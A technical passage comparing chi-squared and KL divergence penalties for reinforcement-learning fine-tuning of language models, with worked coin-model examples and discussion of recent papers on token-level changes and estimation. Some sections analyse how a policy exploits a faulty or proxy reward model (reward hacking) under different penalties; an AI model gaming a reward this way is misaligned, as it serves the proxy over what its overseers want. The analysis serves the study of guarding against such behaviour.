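Some changes to a model cause no growth with output length. The simplest is to filter the output by sampling responses from the reference model until one passes a check, then returning that one. This makes every passing response more likely by the same factor, one over the pass rate. van Erven and Harremoës use this as their first example and note that the Rényi divergence then has the same value at every order. With a pass rate of one in 16, KL is $\log 16 = 2.77$ nats and χ² is 15, whether the responses have ten tokens or ten thousand. The bound $1 + \chi^2 \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ holds with equality because $L_T$ is the same for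 every response the filtered model can return.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a softer kind of selection. The reference model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest reward becomes the output. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given response. If there are no ties, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so this is the sequence ratio, and

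$$1 + \chi^2 = \int_0^1 \big(n u^{n-1}\big)^2 \, du = \frac{n^2}{2n - 1} .$$

For $n = 16$, $1 + \chi^2$ is $256/31 \approx 8.26$, so $\chi^2$ is about 7.3. The formula does not depend on response length. Ties can only make the value smaller.

The KL of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 nats for $n = 16$. Reaching the 5.0 nats of the 1,000-symbol coin model takes $n \approx 406$, which gives a χ² of about 200. So two models at the same distance in KL can have χ² values of 200 and 21,000. Best-of-$n$ can never make a response more than $n$ times as likely as before, whereas the coin model can raise the probability of the all-heads string by a factor of $1.1^{1000}$, or about $10^{41}$. (The policy that is optimal under a χ² penalty also has a bounded ratio when the reward is bounded.)

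We can also write the best-of-16 model as an autoregressive model with its own next-token distributions. Its order-2 divergence is $\log 8.26 = 2.1$ nats for the whole response, so its token-level differences must be small at most positions of a long response or confined to a few of them. In a 1,000-token response, it could not have a token-level χ² above 0.0021 at every prefix. Exponential growth requires token-level differences that persist as responses get longer, but the total divergence from best-of-16 selection stays fixed.

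### Changes at a few tokens

χ² also stops growing with length when the two models differ only at a fixed number of positions. If only the first ten symbols of the coin model are biased, χ² is $1.01^{10} - 1 = 0.105$ for any string of ten or more symbols.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found something close to this in real models. They trained two open-weight models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, and compared the next-token distributions before and after training at identical prefixes. The KL divergence between them peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterward. The probability of opening with a paragraph break and "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo, and the probability of opening with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen.

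If we treat all other openings as one outcome, which can only lower the divergences, these shifts give the following values:

| Model | Cue probability before | Cue probability after | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 7.6 |

These rough figures would apply to responses of any length only if training had changed nothing else. But the KL after the opening is small, not zero, and Wang and colleagues followed the responses for up to 4,096 tokens. A leftover KL of 0.002 nats per token would be hard to see on a plot next to the peak at the opening. Over 4,000 tokens it adds up to 8 nats, which alone would put χ² at about 3,000 or more. A small change that persists over a long response can therefore increase χ² more than a conspicuous change at the start.

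### How many tokens reinforcement learning changes

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of this. It compares Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, with two versions that other groups had trained on problems with checkable answers. One version, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO under fairly strict limits on how far the policy could move. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability. Meng and colleagues had each trained model answer problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition, and computed how much it differed from the original model at every position.

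More than 98 percent of positions had almost no divergence for SimpleRL, and more than 83 percent for DAPO. Divergence was highest near the start of responses and rose slightly at the end, but individual responses had large differences scattered throughout. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers, changed many more positions.

They then tested how much these few positions matter. The original model wrote the responses, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two diverged by more than a threshold. On the 2024 exam, changing 38 tokens per response was enough to raise the original model's accuracy from 8 percent to over 25 percent, matching SimpleRL. Matching DAPO's accuracy of about 44 percent took 280 changed tokens per response.

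Meng and colleagues did not compute χ², but their counts allow a rough calculation. Suppose each of those tokens came from a position with two candidates, where the original model's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 and training swapped them. Such a swap has a KL of 0.081 nats and a token-level χ² of 0.167. If training changed nothing else, the totals would be:

| Trained model and exam | Changed tokens | KL (nats) | χ² |
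|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 | 3.1 | 350 |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 | 19 | $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 | 23 | $5.6 \times 10^{18}$ |

The swap is my assumption, but I don't think it exaggerates. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that training changed the preferred token at only 1.0 to 4.1 percent of positions, and that the new favorite was on average about the original model's second choice, so a typical change reorders the top candidates. The 60/40 swap is also modest in size, with a smaller χ² than any position Meng and colleagues counted as highly divergent. They used that label for positions with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1. This divergence averages the KL of each model from an even mixture of the two, and it is never more than $\log(1 + c_t/2)$, so every such position has a token-level χ²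 of at least 0.21.

So a change that looks sparse can still produce an enormous χ² if the number of changed tokens grows with the length of the response, as it seems to. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, which used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This happened at about 4 percent of positions, and the average share per response stayed between 4.3 and 4.7 percent on each of four years of the AIME. In a sample of 38 successful responses, the first fifth of the text contained 26 percent of the replacements, and the sparsest tenth contained 8 percent. The replacements were therefore spread fairly evenly, and a typical response of about 6,200 tokens contained roughly 250 of them.

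Zhang and colleagues also tested the opening alone. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the accuracy gain from training, and the later replacements added more than that. For this model, at least, some of the important changes came after the first few tokens.

We can't learn much about rare tokens from either experiment. Meng and colleagues looked at the trained model's most likely token at each highly divergent position. About 5 percent of these tokens for DAPO, and almost none for SimpleRL, had a probability below 0.01 in the original model. But a token can dominate χ² without being either model's most likely token. The token from the earlier example, which went from one in a million to one in a hundred, multiplies $1 + \chi^2$ by 101. Yet the Jensen–Shannon divergence at its position is only 0.0035, so that position would have counted as one where the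 models agree.

The main divergence figures on AIME come from truncated distributions, in which each model keeps only its most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.7. This matches how Meng and colleagues sampled the responses, but it excludes most rare tokens. It can also make χ² infinite if the trained model keeps a token that the original model's truncation removes. Most positions still barely changed when Meng and colleagues used estimates of the full distributions, but that finding doesn't put an upper limit on χ².

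### Two consequences for a penalty

After 1,000 symbols of the coin model, one more symbol adds 0.005 to KL, the same as the first symbol did. It adds

$$1.01^{1001} - 1.01^{1000} = 0.01 \times 1.01^{1000} \approx 210$$

to χ². The first symbol added 0.01. With the penalty weight $\beta = 0.05$ and a reward between 0 and 1, the extra symbol costs 0.00025 under KL and more than 10 under χ², which is ten times the largest possible reward. A weight that suits short responses therefore makes the same small habit prohibitively expensive in long ones.

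Removing the bias from any one of the 1,001 symbols would lower χ² by the same 210, so the increase is not specific to the last symbol. The amount that a departure at one token adds to χ² depends on all the departures elsewhere in the response, including later ones.

In training, the penalty is also an average over prompts, and the prompts with long answers dominate it. Suppose 99 percent of prompts have answers of 100 coin symbols and 1 percent have answers of 1,000. The long answers account for 9 percent of the average KL but more than 99 percent of the average χ², which is 211. If we choose $\beta$ to keep the average penalty manageable, the penalty on the short answers almost vanishes. Dividing each prompt's χ² by the length of its answer hardly helps, because the χ² of a long answer is more than 12,000 times that of a short one, and the division reduces that ratio only by a factor of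 ten.

### How much of this is a matter of scale

For a single prompt, these numbers can make χ² look more extreme than it is. Suppose we set a hard limit instead of a penalty and allow any policy with a χ² of at most 21,000. The order-2 divergence, ln(1 + χ²), increases with χ², so limiting it to 9.95 nats allows exactly the same policies and gives the same best policy. Spread over 1,000 tokens, 9.95 nats is only about 0.01 nats per token.

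For the coin model, the change of scale removes the whole explosion, since the order-2 divergence stays at about twice KL. For rare tokens, a large gap remains. The token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred adds 4.6 nats to the order-2 divergence at its position and 0.08 nats to KL, a factor of 56. This gap reflects a real difference in what the two divergences measure.

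The equivalence also fails for averages over prompts, where a limit on the average of χ² allows different policies from a limit on the average of $\log(1 + \chi^2)$. The average of $\log(1 + \chi^2)$ weights long answers in proportion to their length, as KL does, while the average of χ² gives them nearly all the weight.

It also does not carry over completely to penalties, even for one prompt. van Erven and Harremoës note that the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 is not convex in its first argument. χ² is convex, so the average reward minus χ² has a single local maximum, whereas the average reward minus log(1 + χ²), the Rényi divergence of order 2, can have several.

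This can matter a lot, as in the earlier example of a faulty reward model that rewards only a one-in-a-billion bad response. With $\log(1 + \chi^2)$ as the penalty and $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy writes the bad response 11 times in a billion, just as it does under the χ² penalty. Always writing the bad response would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of $0.05 \times \log 10^9 = 1.04$. At $\beta = 0.04$ that penalty falls to 0.83, which is less than the reward, so the best policy writes the bad response every time. Under the χ² penalty at the same $\beta$, the best policy writes it only about 14 times in a billion.

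## Why a sequence-level chi-squared penalty does not split into per-token rewards

KL splits exactly into per-token rewards because the logarithm of the sequence's probability ratio is a sum over tokens. χ² is also a sum over tokens, but each term is weighted by the probability ratio of the whole prefix. The penalty for a token therefore depends on the probabilities of earlier tokens in the response, and a reward computed from that token's probabilities alone cannot reproduce it.

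To derive the sum, let $L_t$ be the product of the first $t$ token ratios, with $L_0 = 1$. Token $t$ changes the ratio by $L_t - L_{t-1} = L_{t-1}(\rho_t - 1)$, and these changes add up to

$$L_T - 1 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{t-1}(\rho_t - 1).$$

χ² is the average of the left side over responses from the trained model. On the right side, fix the prefix before token $t$. Then $L_{t-1}$ is a constant and $\rho_t - 1$ averages $c_t$, the token-level χ². So

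$$\chi^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L_{t-1}\, c_t\big].$$

The KL chain rule has the same form but without the weight $L_{t-1}$. In the coin model, $c_t$ is 0.01 at every position, so all the exponential growth comes from $L_{t-1}$, whose average under the trained model is $1.01^{t-1}$. The first symbol therefore contributes 0.01 to χ² and the thousandth about 208.

The formula also holds when tokens are dependent. In the earlier pair of coins, the trained model favors heads on the second coin only when the first lands heads. The first coin contributes 0.01. The second contributes $0.55 \times 1.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00605$, where 1.1 is the prefix ratio after heads. They sum to 0.01605, which matches the direct calculation.

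### The product form

We can write the same quantity as a product. The average of $L_t^2$ under the reference model is one plus the χ² of the first $t$ tokens. Dividing each of these averages by the one before it and multiplying the quotients gives

$$1 + \chi^2 = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim q_t}[c_t]\Big), \qquad q_t(h) \propto \frac{\pi(h)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)}.$$

This also holds for dependent tokens, but the prefixes must be drawn from $q_t$, which is neither model's distribution. In the coin model, $q_t$ gives heads a probability of $0.605/1.01 = 0.599$, about twice as far from 0.5 as the trained model's 0.55.

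*Markov Categories and Entropy* (2022) states the corresponding rule for Rényi divergences. The exponential of the divergence between two joint distributions is a weighted combination of the exponentials of the conditional divergences. *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) gives a version for every finite order except 1, where the KL chain rule applies instead. At order 2 the weights are $\pi(h)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)$, the same as in Leinster's chain rule.

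No third model could generate all the prefixes either, except in special cases. For a single autoregressive model to sample prefixes from every $q_t$, dropping the last token from prefixes drawn from $q_{t+1}$ would have to give the distribution $q_t$. Dropping that token gives $q_t(h)$ multiplied by $1 + c_t(h)$ and rescaled, which equals $q_t(h)$ only when $c_t$ is the same after every prefix.

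### How the penalty strength changes along a response

Consider everything that the penalized objective contains about responses that begin with a prefix $h$. It comes to

$$\pi(h) \Big( \text{average reward after } h \;-\; \beta\, L(h)\,\big(1 + \chi^2_h\big) \Big),$$

where $L(h)$ is the ratio of the prefix and $\chi^2_h$ is the χ² between the two models' continuations. The best continuation therefore solves an ordinary χ²-penalized problem in which the penalty weight is $\beta L(h)$ instead of $\beta$. After a prefix that the trained model is ten times likelier to write than the reference model, further drift costs ten times as much. After a prefix that it has learned to avoid, drift is cheap.

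The two-coin example from the KL calculation shows this in numbers. The reference model flips two fair coins, the reward is 1 for heads-heads and 0 otherwise, and the penalty is now $0.5\,\chi^2$. If $p$ is the probability of heads-heads, the best policy maximizes

$$p - 0.5 \, \frac{(p - 0.25)^2}{0.25 \times 0.75},$$

which gives $p = 0.4375$, with 0.1875 for each of the other strings. Written token by token, this policy chooses heads with probability 0.625 on the first coin and 0.7 on the second coin after a first heads. The prefix ratio after heads is $0.625/0.5 = 1.25$, so the penalty weight on the second coin is 0.625, and with that weight 0.7 is indeed the best choice.

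Under KL, we could work backward from the last token, because the value of a prefix did not depend on how likely the policy was to reach it. Here the choice on the second coin needs the number 1.25, which comes from the choice on the first. Backward calculation still works if the value is a function of both the prefix and its ratio $\ell$:

$$V(h, \ell) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid h)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, V\big(ha,\, \ell \rho_a\big), \qquad V(y, \ell) = r(x,y) - \beta \ell \ \text{ at the end},$$

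where $\rho_a$ is the token ratio of $a$. The program has to solve every prefix for a whole range of possible ratios, where KL needed a single number.

### Exact rewards

The simplest exact method sets the reward at the last token to $r(x,y)$ minus a multiple of the whole-sequence ratio $L_T$, and gives every earlier token zero reward. This keeps the sequence-level optimum, but the learning algorithm must infer which tokens caused a large ratio, and the penalty varies enormously from response to response.

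The multiple has to be $2\beta$ when the training code treats the reward as a fixed number, as policy-gradient code normally does. The reason is that

$$\nabla \chi^2 = \nabla \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = 2\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L_T \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

KL has no such factor of 2, because the extra term from differentiating the logarithm averages to zero. In the two-coin example, a penalty of $0.5\,L_T$ instead of $L_T$ gives a heads-heads probability of 0.625 instead of 0.4375. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of χ², whose derivative contains a factor of one half that cancels the 2. They therefore subtract $\lambda/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the ratio from the reward, where $\lambda$ is their penalty weight.

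Giving each token $t$ its own increment, $L_{t-1}(\rho_t - 1)$, also spreads the penalty over the response. The increments add up to $L_T - 1$, so this split is exact too, with the same factor of two. A coin string of 1,000 symbols with 550 heads, the average number under the trained model, has a ratio of about 150. The next symbol changes that ratio by about 15, up for heads and down for tails, whereas the first symbol in the string changes it by only 0.1.

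The increments give some help with credit. When the gradient for token $t$ is computed, the increments before it can go, because $y_t$ cannot affect them. What remains is

$$L_T - L_{t-1} = L_{t-1}\big(\rho_t \rho_{t+1} \cdots \rho_T - 1\big).$$

Under KL, the same step removed the past terms completely, but here $L_{t-1}$ remains as a factor. Replacing $\rho_t - 1$ with its exact average over the vocabulary, $c_t$, can reduce the noise a little further, but the prefix ratio still comes from a single sampled path.

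Keeping the running product takes little compute. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) already does this for another purpose, correcting for training data generated by an older policy. Its method weights each token's gradient by the ratio of the text up to that token and leaves out the ratios of later tokens, which would only add variance.

### A plain sum of token-level χ²

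Most attempts to use χ² per token drop the prefix ratio and penalize the average of $\sum_t c_t$. This restores much of KL's convenience. The sum grows linearly with length, reaching 10 for 1,000 coin symbols. A program can compute each term exactly from two next-token distributions, and a single backward pass gives the best policy. But this penalty is not the sequence-level χ² and has a different optimum.

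For the two coins, we again work backward from the second coin. After a first heads, the best probability of a second heads is 0.75, which gives a value of 0.625 at that point. The best probability of heads on the first coin is then 0.656. The probability of two heads is therefore 0.492 under per-token penalties, compared with 0.4375 under the sequence-level penalty.

The difference can be far larger. Suppose that the bad response which fools the reward model consists of 20 tokens, and that the reference model writes each of them with probability one half, like 20 heads in a row from a fair coin. The whole response then has a probability of about one in a million. The faulty reward is 1 for this response and 0 for all others, and $\beta = 0.05$. Under the sequence-level penalty, the best policy writes the bad response 11 times as often as the reference model, or about once in 95,000 tries.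 Under the plain sum, it writes it 44 percent of the time. (Under KL with the same $\beta$ the figure is 99.8 percent.)

The plain sum fails here because raising a token's probability from one half to one adds only 1 to the sum, however many other tokens the policy has already forced. In the sequence-level χ², each forced token doubles $1 + \chi^2$, so 20 of them multiply it by about a million. If the response's rarity came entirely from a single token with a probability of one in a million, the two penalties would be identical. The protection from a token-level penalty therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits the bad response.

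The plain sum is neither an upper nor a lower bound on χ². It is far too low for the coin model, but it can also be too high. Suppose the trained model gives heads a probability of 0.45 on the first coin and, after heads, always produces heads again. The sum is $0.01 + 0.45 = 0.46$, but χ² is only $0.01 + 0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.415$, because the larger departure follows a prefix that is less likely under the trained model than under the reference.

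### Step-wise bounds in distillation

In *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) look for similar splits for four f-divergences, which average a convex function of the density ratio. They prove that KL in both directions and the Jensen–Shannon divergence split exactly into steps. For total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, they prove only an upper bound. χ² is also an f-divergence, but it is not one of the four they study.

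Splitting the Jensen–Shannon divergence into per-token terms still requires the prefix ratio $L$. The divergence compares each model with the even mixture of the two models over *whole responses*, so the split needs that mixture's next-token distributions. After a prefix with ratio $L$, the mixture gives weight $L/(1+L)$ to one model's next-token distribution and $1/(1+L)$ to the other's, so an even mixture of the two is correct only when $L = 1$.

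Total variation has a simple step-wise bound because the next-token probabilities that multiply a difference between two prefix probabilities sum to one, so the difference passes to the next step without growing. The bound is loose, however. For 1,000 coin symbols it is 50, while total variation is about 0.89 and can never exceed 1. χ² squares the probability ratio, so differences grow from step to step, and no sum of average token-level χ² values can be an upper bound on the sequence-level χ².

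A loose bound can still make a good training loss. When Wen and colleagues trained small student models to turn data records into sentences, the one trained on the total variation bound scored 46.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with 46.85 for Jensen–Shannon and 46.24 for KL. A per-token χ² loss could also be useful for training, but it would not have the sequence-level guarantees.

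### A penalty on log(1 + χ²)

A penalty on $\log(1+\chi^2)$ avoids the exponential growth, but it splits exactly into terms $\log(1 + c_t)$ only for independent tokens. For dependent tokens, the product form gives

$$\log(1 + \chi^2) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim q_t}[c_t]\Big),$$

so the terms add up but again require prefixes from $q_t$.

Nor does it assign a penalty to a single response. KL is an average over responses, so each response can carry its own share, $\log L_T$. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of an average. Its gradient is

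$$\nabla \log(1+\chi^2) = 2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{L_T}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_T]}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right],$$

and the denominator requires the average ratio over all responses to the prompt.

This is the χ² gradient divided by $1 + \chi^2$, so the effective penalty weight falls as the policy drifts, which is why the policy suddenly jumps to the bad response in the earlier example. For the two coins with $\beta = 0.5$, the best heads-heads probability is 0.5.

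### A budget along every path

A cap on the running sum of $\log(1 + c_t)$ does limit the sequence-level χ², provided it holds along every response that the trained model could write. Let $S_t$ be the sum up to and including position $t$, and suppose that $S_T \le B$ on every path. The proof uses the same fact as the earlier bounds for dependent tokens: under the reference model, $L_t^2 e^{-S_t}$ is a martingale, meaning that after any prefix its expected next value equals its current one. Its average therefore stays at the starting value of one, and

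$$1 + \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[L_T^2 e^{-S_T} \cdot e^{S_T}\big] \le e^B.$$

This argument comes from differential privacy, where an analyst runs a series of computations on a dataset while trying to limit what the results reveal about any one person. The Rényi divergence compares the results with and without that person's data. Each computation may depend on earlier results, just as each token depends on its prefix. *Local Distribution Obfuscation via Probability Coupling* (2019) notes that in this adaptive setting, simple composition rules hold for KL but not for f-divergences in general.

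*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) shows that Rényi bounds add up if each step has a limit fixed in advance. *Shifted Composition I* (2023) proves a rule of this kind by taking the worst prefix at each position. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, let the loss at each step depend on the earlier outputs and require only that the total stay within the budget on every path. The proof above is their proof at order 2, but with an equality in place of their inequality. Theirs is an inequality because they take the worst case over many pairs of datasets.

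The path-wise bound can be much tighter than the bound that takes the worst prefix at every position. Suppose the trained model favors heads only in the first half of a 1,000-symbol string after one opening, and only in the second half after another. The worst-prefix bound is then $1 + \chi^2 \le 1.01^{1000}$, about 21,000. Each path contains only 500 biased positions, so the path-wise bound is $1.01^{500}$, about 145.

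A text-generation program can enforce the budget as it writes. Because $c_t$ depends only on the prefix, the program can compute it before drawing the token. If the next position would exceed $B$, the program can switch to the reference model for the rest of the response, which uses no more of the budget. Feldman and Zrnic prove that the guarantee still holds under this kind of stopping rule. They also allow an analyst whose next computation would exceed the budget to replace it with one that uses less and continue. For text, the program could mix the trained model's next-token distribution with the reference model's until the position fits within the remaining budget.

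A limit of 2.1 nats, which corresponds to best-of-16 sampling, allows 212 biased coin symbols, and every later symbol must be fair. A position where a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred adds 4.6 nats. This amount is added even if the response contains some other token at that position, because $c_t$ is an average over the tokens that could have come next.

The budget is much easier to compute than χ² because it doesn't require an estimate of $L_T$, but it restricts the policy more. In the two-coin example, the sequence-level optimum has a χ² of 0.1875 and writes heads-heads with probability 0.4375. If we set $B = \log 1.1875$ to guarantee that χ² is at most 0.1875, the best policy within the budget writes heads-heads with probability 0.422. Its χ² is only 0.165, because paths that start with tails don't use all of their budget.

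Limiting the *average* of the running sum is less restrictive but guarantees almost nothing about χ². Suppose both models write a certain first token 1 percent of the time, and the running sum then reaches 20 nats. After every other first token, the models agree. The average sum is 0.2 nats, while χ² is $0.01 \times (e^{20} - 1)$, or nearly five million. Monitoring only sampled responses during training could easily miss such a branch.

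### When the versions agree

For a small drift over a short output, the prefix ratio stays near one, so dropping it changes little. The table gives the best heads-heads probability in the two-coin example at the original $\beta$ and at ten times that value. The KL penalty has weight $2\beta$ because χ² is about twice KL for small drifts.

| Penalty | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta\,\chi^2$ on the whole response | 0.438 | 0.2688 |
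| $\beta \log(1+\chi^2)$ | 0.500 | 0.2688 |
| $\beta$ times the sum of token-level χ² | 0.492 | 0.2692 |
| $2\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | 0.475 | 0.2692 |

With the stronger penalty, all four policies stay close to the reference value of 0.25 and are almost the same.

In work on distillation, Zucchet and Linderman note that forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient when the student is close to the teacher at every prefix, and the argument extends to other f-divergences. This result concerns next-token distributions with a fixed source of prefixes. Over a long response, the two models can be close at every token and still have a prefix ratio far from one. The error from dropping the prefix ratio at position $t$ is the average of $(L_{t-1} - 1)\,c_t$. In the coin model, the accumulated error is 5 percent of the plain sum after 10 symbols and 70 percent after 100.

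### Token-level χ² in practice

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces clipping with a token-level χ² penalty. PPO and GRPO stop learning from a token once its ratio moves outside a narrow band around one. Its method, R²VPO, instead subtracts $\lambda(\rho_t - 1)^2$ for each token, with $\lambda = 0.04$. The denominator of $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the policy that generated the training data, a slightly older version of the trained model, rather than under the fixed reference model. For a given prefix, the penalty averaged over tokens sampled from that older policy is $\lambda$ times the token-level χ².

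The paper justifies the penalty by noting that KL is about half of χ² when drift is small, and adds that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about one eighth of χ². This approximation is reasonable for a comparison with a recent policy. R²VPO reuses responses from at most the last four rounds of data collection, which limits how far the ratios move from one.

The experiments cover three small open-weight models and five sets of competition mathematics problems. The baselines are GRPO and three methods that relax or replace its clipping. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

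| Model | GRPO | Best baseline | R²VPO, fresh data | R²VPO, reused data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openPangu-Embedded-1B | 27.0 | 28.0 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| openPangu-Embedded-7B | 55.0 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.2 | 31.2 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

The paper's reported average gain of about 17 percent is over plain GRPO on the last model. The gain over the best baseline on that model is 9 percent, and on the other two models R²VPO and the best baseline are nearly tied. The improvement is clear only with reused data, so the reuse may contribute as much as the penalty.

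*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* also presents the penalty as numerically safer than reverse KL for tokens that the sampling policy rarely generates. In the exact averages, however, a token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred adds far more to χ² than to KL. The sampled penalty usually looks stable because the sampling policy generates that token only once in a million draws.

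When such a token appears, the penalty's gradient is very large. For R²VPO it is proportional to $2\lambda\rho_t(\rho_t - 1)$, which is 0.009 at a ratio of 1.1 and 792 at a ratio of 100. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that a per-token regularizer should have bounded gradient weights because a language model's vocabulary has a long tail of rare tokens. It finds that even standard KL and total variation penalties can underperform because of the shape of their gradients. An unclipped χ² penalty is worse by the paper's criterion of bounded weights.

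*Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026) trains diffusion language models, which fill in many positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The paper cites Huang and colleagues' work on χ² as motivation for an extra term that acts only on outliers, the tokens whose log-ratio is unusually large and positive. The term squares each outlier's excess and averages over the outliers. Ten equally large outliers therefore produce the same penalty as one, whereas in the sequence-level χ² each additional outlier would multiply the penalty.

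### Per-action penalties and occupancy measures

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for applying the penalty to a policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The usual alternative adds up the divergences between action distributions at the states the policy visits. They prove in Theorem A.5 that this sum can fail as a penalty for any f-divergence, including χ², even after any increasing function is applied to the total.

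The proof uses four states. Two are included only to make the proxy reward correlate with the true reward under the base policy. In the third state, the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is −1. In the fourth, the true reward is −1 and the proxy reward is 1, and the policy can never leave that state. At each step, the base policy moves from the third state to the fourth with probability $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the hacking policy does so with probability $2(1-\gamma)$.

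When $\gamma = 0.99$ and the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.5, the hacking policy moves 2 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The χ² between the two action distributions is 0.0101, and with a weight of one, the average penalty over time is 0.0008. The proxy reward rises by 0.083 and the true reward falls by the same amount. As $\gamma$ approaches one, the penalty goes to zero, but the loss of true reward remains.

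This environment differs from text generation because many different histories lead to its fourth state. In text, the state is the prefix, so exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in their Lemma A.7 that under this condition, in a deterministic environment, the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the per-action KLs. The gap between these two KL quantities that the theorem relies on therefore does not exist for text.

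The lemma covers only KL. To see what happens with χ², note that both models' occupancies of a given prefix and next token contain the same discount factor, which cancels in the ratio and leaves $L_t$. The occupancy χ² is therefore a weighted average of prefix values:

$$\chi^2_{\text{occ}} = \sum_{t \ge 1} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t-1}\, \chi^2_t,$$

where $\chi^2_t$ is the χ² of the first $t$ tokens. After the response ends, padding keeps $\chi^2_t$ at its final value.

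For 1,000 coin symbols and $\gamma = 0.999$, the occupancy χ² is about 8,600, while the discounted sum of token-level χ² is 6.3. As $\gamma$ approaches one, the occupancy χ² approaches the sequence-level value of 21,000. Treating the whole response as a single action also gives 21,000, and Laidlaw and colleagues use that formulation in their language-model experiments.

Stronger discounting limits the growth. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the occupancy χ² of the same string is only 9.5. But a departure at the 500th symbol has less than 1 percent of the weight of one at the start, so the penalty hardly covers the second half of the response. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma = 1$, as R²VPO does, because the reward arrives only at the end.

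## Estimating chi-squared from sampled responses

Like KL, χ² over whole responses has to come from samples. Two of its three forms give an estimator directly. We can draw $N$ responses from the trained model and average $L_T$, or draw them from the reference model and average $L_T^2$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_T(y_i), \quad y_i \sim \pi, \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_T(y_i)^2, \quad y_i \sim \pi_{\text{ref}} .$$

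Both equal $1 + \chi^2$ on average. How far they scatter depends on higher moments of the ratio. Write $M_k$ for the average of $L_T^k$ under the reference model, so that $M_1 = 1$ and $M_2 = 1 + \chi^2$. The average of $L_T^2$ under the trained model is then $M_3$. Dividing each estimator's variance by the square of its mean gives

$$\text{from } \pi:\ \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{M_3}{M_2^2} - 1\right), \qquad\qquad \text{from } \pi_{\text{ref}}:\ \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{M_4}{M_2^2} - 1\right).$$

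The variance of the first estimator depends on the third moment, $M_3$, and that of the second on the fourth, $M_4$. For independent tokens, the moments multiply across positions. One symbol of the coin model has $M_2 = 1.01$, $M_3 = 1.03$ and $M_4 = 1.0601$, so over $T$ symbols the fractions $M_3/M_2^2$ and $M_4/M_2^2$ are about $1.0097^T$ and $1.0392^T$. At 1,000 symbols they are about 15,600 and $5 \times 10^{16}$. A standard error of 10 percent corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01, so it requires 100 times as many responses, or about 1.56 million for the first estimator and $5 \times 10^{18}$ for the second.

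KL behaves in the opposite way. The plain estimate averages $\log L_T$, whose mean and variance both grow in proportion to length, so the relative variance shrinks as $1/T$. These are the numbers of responses needed for a 10 percent standard error:

| Symbols | KL | χ², sampling from $\pi$ | χ², sampling from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 410 | 11,500 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 1.6 million | $5 \times 10^{18}$ |
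| 10,000 | 4 | $10^{44}$ | $10^{169}$ |

With responses sampled from the trained model, estimating χ² at 100 symbols takes about as many responses as estimating KL. At 1,000 symbols, KL takes a tenth as many responses as it did at 100, while χ² takes 4,000 times as many. Sampling from the reference model would be more convenient because one stored set of responses could be reused throughout a training run, but this is impractical even at 1,000 symbols.

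### Why the estimate usually comes out too low

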